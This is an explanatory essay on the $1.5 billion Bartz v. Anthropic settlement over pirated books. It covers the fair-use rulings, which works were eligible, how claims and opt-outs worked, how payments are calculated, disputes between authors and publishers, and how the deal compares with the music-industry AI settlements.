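The thriller writer Andrea Bartz and the non-fiction authors Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic in 2024. The company had downloaded books from two pirate collections, Library Genesis (LibGen) in June 2021 and Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi) in July 2022, according to *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* by the Authors Guild, a US organisation of professional writers. The two libraries held seven million works, according to *The Anthropic Class Action Settlement* by Writer Beware, a blog that warns authors about bad deals. Anthropic later switched to buying printed books in bulk, cutting off the bindings, scanning the pages and discarding the paper.

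In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled separately on whether each of these uses was fair. He accepted the training, calling it "exceedingly transformative", because a model learns from books in order to produce different text. He also accepted the scanning, because Anthropic had bought each book and replaced the paper copy with a single digital one. He rejected the fair use defence for the pirated files because Anthropic could have bought the books and had kept the files in a permanent library whether or not it meant to train on them. He wrote that buying a copy later would not undo the theft but might reduce the damages.

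Similarly, a museum's good care of a painting does not make up for a bad acquisition. But Anthropic could have bought a lawful copy of almost any novel, while a museum has no such substitute for a looted Pissarro. On Alsup's reasoning, a developer could have avoided the wrong by paying for each book.

### Why Anthropic settled

In July 2025 Alsup certified a class, which let the three authors sue on behalf of every qualifying owner. The class covered only the piracy claims, so his ruling that training was fair use applies only to those three authors. He set a trial for 1 December.

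US law lets the owner of a promptly registered work ask for statutory damages, which a court sets without proof of loss. They normally start at $750 a work and can reach $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For the 482,460 works that the settlement eventually covered, the total could have been anywhere from $362 million to $72 billion, and few companies would let a jury choose a sum in that range.

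The authors had reasons to settle too. Anthropic had asked an appeals court to overturn the class certification, and a jury might have awarded only the minimum statutory damages. Courts have also questioned whether very large statutory awards to large classes are constitutional, so a win could have led to years of appeals. The two sides signed a term sheet in August 2025. Anthropic would pay about $3,100 for each listed work, about four times the usual statutory minimum and 2 per cent of the maximum.

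The ruling also meant that the settlement paid for the taking of files, so nobody had to estimate how much any book had contributed to a model, which no method can do reliably. The settlement pays the same amount for every title, whether it is a bestseller or a monograph that sold 300 copies.

### Which books are on the list

Authors in this case could search a list of works, unlike most authors who suspect a developer of using their books. The lawyers used metadata from the files Anthropic had downloaded to find book numbers, then used those numbers to find entries in the US copyright register. They counted each registration once, which gave the 482,460 works. Alsup then limited the class definition to works on the list, so that everyone would know which claims the settlement ended.

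To be on the list, a book needed an ISBN or an ASIN (Amazon's product number) and had to be registered with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication. The registration also had to come either before Anthropic downloaded the book or within three months of publication. For a novel published in January 2019, the author would be paid if the publisher registered it that March but would get nothing if the publisher waited until October 2022, after the later of the two downloads, even though Anthropic took the same file in both cases.

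The registration rules exist mostly because the law does not allow statutory damages for works registered too late. An owner without a timely registration can still sue for actual losses and a share of the infringer's profits, but both are very hard to prove for one book among millions. Such claims would have added little to the authors' bargaining position and would have complicated a class whose members otherwise had much the same case.

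The registration requirement was still harsh on some publishers and authors. Eight Italian publishers, including Garzanti and Longanesi, asked the court to widen the class or the list. Publishers outside the United States have little reason to use the American register, since copyright does not depend on it. American authors were also excluded, often because a publisher had promised to register a book and failed to do so. Writer Beware reported in April 2026 that Macmillan had promised to pay its authors what they would have received, telling them "this was largely our mistake and we take full responsibility". The Authors Guild has urged other publishers to do the same. One writer complained on social media that a publisher had left three books unregistered and would still collect half of the money for the two it had registered.

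In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who had taken over the case, rejected all requests to add books. She held that people outside the class had no standing to object and that the settlement did not affect them, so they could still sue. Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026) observes that the most substantial objections came from these people. They do keep their claims, as the judge held, but the claims of authors without a timely registration lack most of the value that led Anthropic to settle with everyone else.

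### Claiming, opting out and doing nothing

The court's administrator, the company JND, collected addresses for the owners of the listed books from the Authors Guild, the Science Fiction Writers of America and more than 170 publishers, among others. It wrote to 594,945 possible class members and reached somebody connected with 99.5 per cent of the works. Owners had until 9 February 2026 to opt out and until 30 March to claim.

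On 19 March only 54 per cent of the works had a claim, according to the Authors Guild's *Anthropic Settlement Update*. By mid-April the share was 91.3 per cent, or 440,490 works. The Guild puts the usual claims rate in class actions at around 10 per cent. The size of the payments surely helped, but so did publishers, which could file for thousands of titles at once. An author who missed the deadline may still be paid if the publisher filed a claim and named the author as an owner.

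That leaves 41,970 works that nobody claimed. Apart from the few who opted out, their owners are bound by the settlement and have given up their claims without being paid. Their share goes to the claimants, whose payment rises from about $2,855 to $3,127 a title. The French commission sets money aside for heirs it has not found. Under the authors' settlement, missing owners lose their share much sooner, though the administrator did search hard for them.

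Only 350 owners validly opted out by the deadline, removing 1,802 works from the settlement. The judge allowed two more to opt out late. One was the Mexican novelist Laura Esquivel, who had suffered a stroke and said she could not understand the notice, which she had not received in Spanish. The judge refused the other late requests, including one from an entertainment lawyer whom the administrator had written to three times.

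Around a hundred authors and publishers who opted out have since sued Anthropic, hoping for far more than the settlement's $3,127 a work. They may get it, but Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) notes that the $150,000 maximum applies only to wilful infringement and that $750 is the common award. ClaimsHero, a firm that recruits authors for separate suits, takes 35 per cent with its partner law firms, plus expenses. A client who owns all the rights to a book would have to win at least $4,800 for it to match the settlement, and would probably wait years for the money.

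### From $1.5 billion to one author

Lawyers' fees, costs and awards to the named plaintiffs come out of the fund first. The lawyers originally asked for 20 per cent, or $300 million, and later for 12.5 per cent. Martínez-Olguín thought even that would be a windfall. She multiplied their actual and expected hours by their hourly rates, which came to $27.1 million, then multiplied that by 3.75 to reward the risk and the result. The fee came to $101.6 million, under 7 per cent of the fund, which leaves about $450 more for each claimed title than the original request would have. Authors Alliance calculates that the lawyers still earn about $2,953 an hour. Bartz, Graeber and Johnson get $15,000 each for their work on the case.

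The sum for one title is

(1,500,000,000 − 101,561,111 − 2,635,197 − 18,220,000 − 45,000) / 440,490 ≈ $3,127.

The deductions are the fee, the lawyers' past expenses, a reserve for running the settlement and the awards to the three plaintiffs. Interest should add a little, since the $1.05 billion Anthropic had deposited by September had earned nearly $25 million (Hershberger, 2026, *Widespread Problems as Authors Receive Anthropic Settlement Notices*).

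Anthropic is paying in four instalments, so claimants are also paid in stages. The first payment is $2,203.56 a title, about 70 per cent of the total. A novelist whose book is still in print with a trade publisher splits this equally with the publisher unless one of them asks for a different split, and so receives $1,101.78 now and roughly $460 later. The second payment should come soon, because Anthropic's stock market listing in mid-November obliged it to pay the last $450 million within 30 days instead of by September 2027.

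| Author's situation | Share | First payment | Approximate total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-published, or rights reverted before 10 August 2022 | 100% | $2,203.56 | $3,127 |
| One author with a trade publisher | 50% | $1,101.78 | $1,564 |
| Two co-authors with a trade publisher | 25% each | $550.89 | $782 |
| Textbook author, if the publisher's claim to 90% succeeds | 10% | $220.36 | $313 |

Publishers share in the settlement because US law treats them as owners of the publishing right. When an author grants an exclusive licence in return for royalties, the publisher becomes the "legal owner" of that right and the author keeps a "beneficial" interest in it. The class Alsup certified included both kinds of owner. The equal split between authors and publishers reflects a common clause in trade contracts on dividing money recovered from infringers.

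Many authors dislike the even split with publishers. Writer Beware's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* (2025) reports that publishers showed little interest in the case when it began. The largest of them now collect very large sums. Bloomsbury has 14,087 titles on the list, and half of the payments for them would come to around $22 million, while a mid-list novelist might receive about $1,600 for one book. Publishers can fairly answer that they invested in the books and that authors agreed to this split when they signed, but this applies to books in print, not to a novel that a publisher stopped selling fifteen years ago without formally returning the rights. The Guild has asked publishers to give up their claims to such books.

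The Boston museum decided that David Drake's claim to the jars he made came first, regardless of later ownership records. The Anthropic settlement instead uses such records to determine who is paid.

### Disputes between authors and publishers

In early September 2026 JND showed claimants the other claims on their books, and many authors found that their publishers had claimed too much. Some publishers had claimed half of the payment for books whose rights they had returned long ago, and others had claimed the whole payment for books still in print. Writer Beware received so many reports of the same mistakes that it suspected a fault in the system rather than greed (*Anthropic Copyright Settlement*, 2026). Kensington's chief executive blamed a misunderstanding about the form for bulk claims, and HarperCollins corrected its claims on Harlequin romances within days. Several literary agencies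 also appeared as claimants, though agents do not own rights in the books and at least some of the agencies had filed no claim.

Correcting these errors was difficult. JND reviewed every change by hand but didn't explain this at first, so authors would log in again, see the old figures and enter the same correction several times. Shelley Powers, who writes technical books, had seven titles marked as disputed although she and her publisher agreed on the split. Powers (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Settlement* that she got a useful answer only after telling JND she might ask the judge to step in. Unlike most authors, she had experience with court filings. Writer Beware saw an email from a trading firm offering authors up to $1,500 a book in cash for their claims, less than half of what a claim was worth to an author who owned all the rights.

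The split is more disputed for educational books, because the settlement sets no default for them and their authors often assign the whole copyright to the publisher. Where such a contract doesn't mention damages from infringers, many publishers argue that the ordinary royalty rate should apply, which would leave an author on a 10 per cent royalty with about $313. A royalty compensates the author for each copy that the publisher has paid to edit, print and sell. Publishers had no such costs for the copy Anthropic took, so it is not obvious why the royalty rate should apply. One *For Dummies* author reports that Wiley classed the guides as educational and claimed 90 per cent, although ordinary bookshops sell them.

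The Textbook and Academic Authors Association wrote to the judge on 27 October. PayAuthors' *Textbook and Academic Authors Association tells the Bartz judge the settlement's claim-dispute* (2026) summarises the association's complaint that the process is confusing, full of technical faults and tilted towards publishers. Albanese's *In Letter to the Court, Textbook Authors Complain of Unfair Process* (2026) reports that the association's director, Kim Pawlak, asked the court to recognise "the inherent burden on authors". A retired professor may no longer have the contract that a publisher, with its staff and lawyers, keeps on file.

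Co-claimants had 60 days to reach agreement, twice the original period. After that, JND tries to mediate, and if it fails, either side can go to a special master, Theodore Cheng. He decides based on the law and the contracts, which stay confidential, and neither side can appeal his decision. Some objectors feared that he would favour publishers, but the judge had checked his record for conflicts and rejected the complaint. The Guild will represent its members before him. Confidentiality protects the publishers' contract terms, but it also prevents textbook authors from helping other authors by showing them why they won or lost.

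The first payment did not cover disputed books. The Guild expects those held up only by errors, or by rival publishers of the same book, to be paid in December. There seems to be no public count of the other disputed books. The publisher Bloomsbury received a first payment of $9.3 million, according to EconoTimes' *Bloomsbury Reports £7.2 Million First Receipt From Anthropic Settlement*. That is about 60 per cent of what it would have received from half shares in all its listed titles, so several thousand of them were probably in dispute, unclaimed or back under their authors' control.

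These quarrels resemble the one over the Benin Bronzes. Cambridge kept its bronzes while Nigerians settled who should receive them, but Anthropic had to pay into a fund it does not control before anyone knew who would get what. Anthropic keeps nothing if the claimants cannot agree, and a dispute over one book doesn't delay payment for another.

Three appeals could have delayed the settlement, but they did not stop the first payment. Two came from law firms that want a share of the fees. A class member filed the third, objecting among other things to the exclusion of unregistered books. The payment slipped only from the first half of November to the week of November 23, more than two years after the authors sued and more than five years after the first download.

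### What Anthropic destroys and what it keeps

Anthropic must destroy every file it downloaded from the two pirate libraries and every copy made from those files, except what the law requires it to preserve. That exception could apply for some time, because Anthropic would normally have to keep evidence for the lawsuits by authors who opted out.

Anthropic keeps its models under the settlement. One objector asked the court to order their deletion, and others wanted Anthropic to credit its sources or to stop training on scanned books. The judge replied that these requests went beyond the settlement. She also cited Anthropic's statement that it had not used the pirate collections, or any part of them, to train any language model it had released commercially. News reports often describe the training differently. The Associated Press, in a story carried by Fortune (2026), wrote that the company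 had used pirated copies to train its Claude chatbot.

If Anthropic's statement is accurate, there is no commercial model to delete, and the case for algorithmic disgorgement fails. The statement does not cover models the company built for research and never released, which could have helped it learn which kinds of books were worth buying. The authors' lawyers had seen a good deal of internal evidence before they accepted the statement. Outsiders cannot check it, just as they could not check that Everalbum had deleted its face-recognition models.

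Destroying the files gives authors little they can use. The pirate libraries are still online, and under Alsup's ruling Anthropic can buy a copy of any of the books and scan it. The main benefit is that Anthropic, which took the books without paying, no longer has the pirated files to draw on for later models.

In exchange for the payment and the deletion, the authors and publishers gave up their claims over what Anthropic did with the listed books before 25 August 2025. The release covers copying for AI training as well as the downloads, but not the text a model produces, so an author whose passages turn up in a chatbot's answer can still sue. Class members therefore gave up past training claims in a case that the court had certified only for piracy. Given Alsup's view of training, most of them probably expected little from those claims, but an appeals court might yet take a different view.

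This settlement is still safer for the authors than the permanent one Léone Meyer signed over her family's Pissarro, because it doesn't cover training after August 2025. If US courts decide that training needs permission, the authors can sue over any training on their books after that date.

### A price for piracy

In *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement*, the Authors Guild welcomed the approval because it shows that downloading books from pirate sites on an industrial scale "carries a hefty price tag". Two months later, it told publishers in a statement that the settlement "does not come close to remedying the harm" that AI companies have done by using books and journalism. The statements are compatible because the first is about how a company got the books and the second is about what AI does to the people who write them.

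Anthropic is paying far more than it would have cost to act lawfully. If buying and scanning a used book costs $20, seven million books would cost $140 million, less than a tenth of the settlement. A developer that plans ahead will now buy the books, which is presumably what the law intends. A developer in a hurry may still download them, because downloading took Anthropic far less time than buying and scanning would have, and the settlement came four years later, when the company could easily raise the money. The deterrent effect depends on how much a head start is worth, and in a fast-growing industry it may be worth more than $1.5 billion.

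If Anthropic had bought a second-hand copy of a novel in 2021 and trained on it, the author would have received nothing, because authors earn no royalty on used books. The novelist in the example is about $1,560 better off because the company pirated the book instead. The settlement addresses only how Anthropic obtained its copy of each book. It pays nothing for the book's use in training, which is the wrong identified by Goetze's labour argument.

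The objectors who wanted a licensing scheme therefore raised the right issue, but the judge could not grant their request, because a judge reviewing a settlement can only approve or reject it. Rejection would have sent the authors to trial in a court that had already found training on lawfully bought books to be fair use. The Google Books case shows the risk. In 2011 a judge rejected a settlement that would have paid authors whose books Google had scanned, partly because it released claims about Google's future use of their books. The authors kept litigating, lost on fair use in 2015 and received nothing. Alsup noted that Anthropic would pay about ten times the maximum Google's deal had offered per book, without any release of future claims.

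Lawyers have concluded that the money is in piracy claims. In October 2026, according to Writer Beware, authors filed four more group suits against Meta, with more than 200 plaintiffs, all based on pirated books. Such suits are easier to win, but they cover only the books a developer pirated, and developers have little reason to pirate more. A ruling that training itself is unlawful would help every author whose work a developer has used, including those who never registered a copyright.

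### Other settlements that pay creators

The other large AI settlements of 2025 were between music companies and start-ups that generate songs. Universal Music settled with Udio in October 2025, and Warner Music settled with Udio and Suno the following month, about 17 months after suing them. The authors and Anthropic reached terms somewhat sooner, in about a year.

Unlike the authors' settlement, the music settlements licensed the record companies' music for new services, so that use would continue with permission and payment. Warner said its artists could decide whether these services might use their voices and songs. But the companies kept the sums secret, so nobody outside them can work out what a session musician or songwriter received. An author, by contrast, can look up a book on the Anthropic list, read the court's order and calculate the payment to within a few dollars.

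A record company can settle quickly for thousands of musicians without asking them, because it owns or controls the recordings. The three writers had to find the owners of nearly half a million books and let each one opt out or object. That took longer and led to the arguments over percentages, but it put a payment in the name of the person who wrote the book. Musicians with a label depend on their contracts for any share. Illustrators have no label to negotiate for them, and most lack the registration that would get them into a class like this one.
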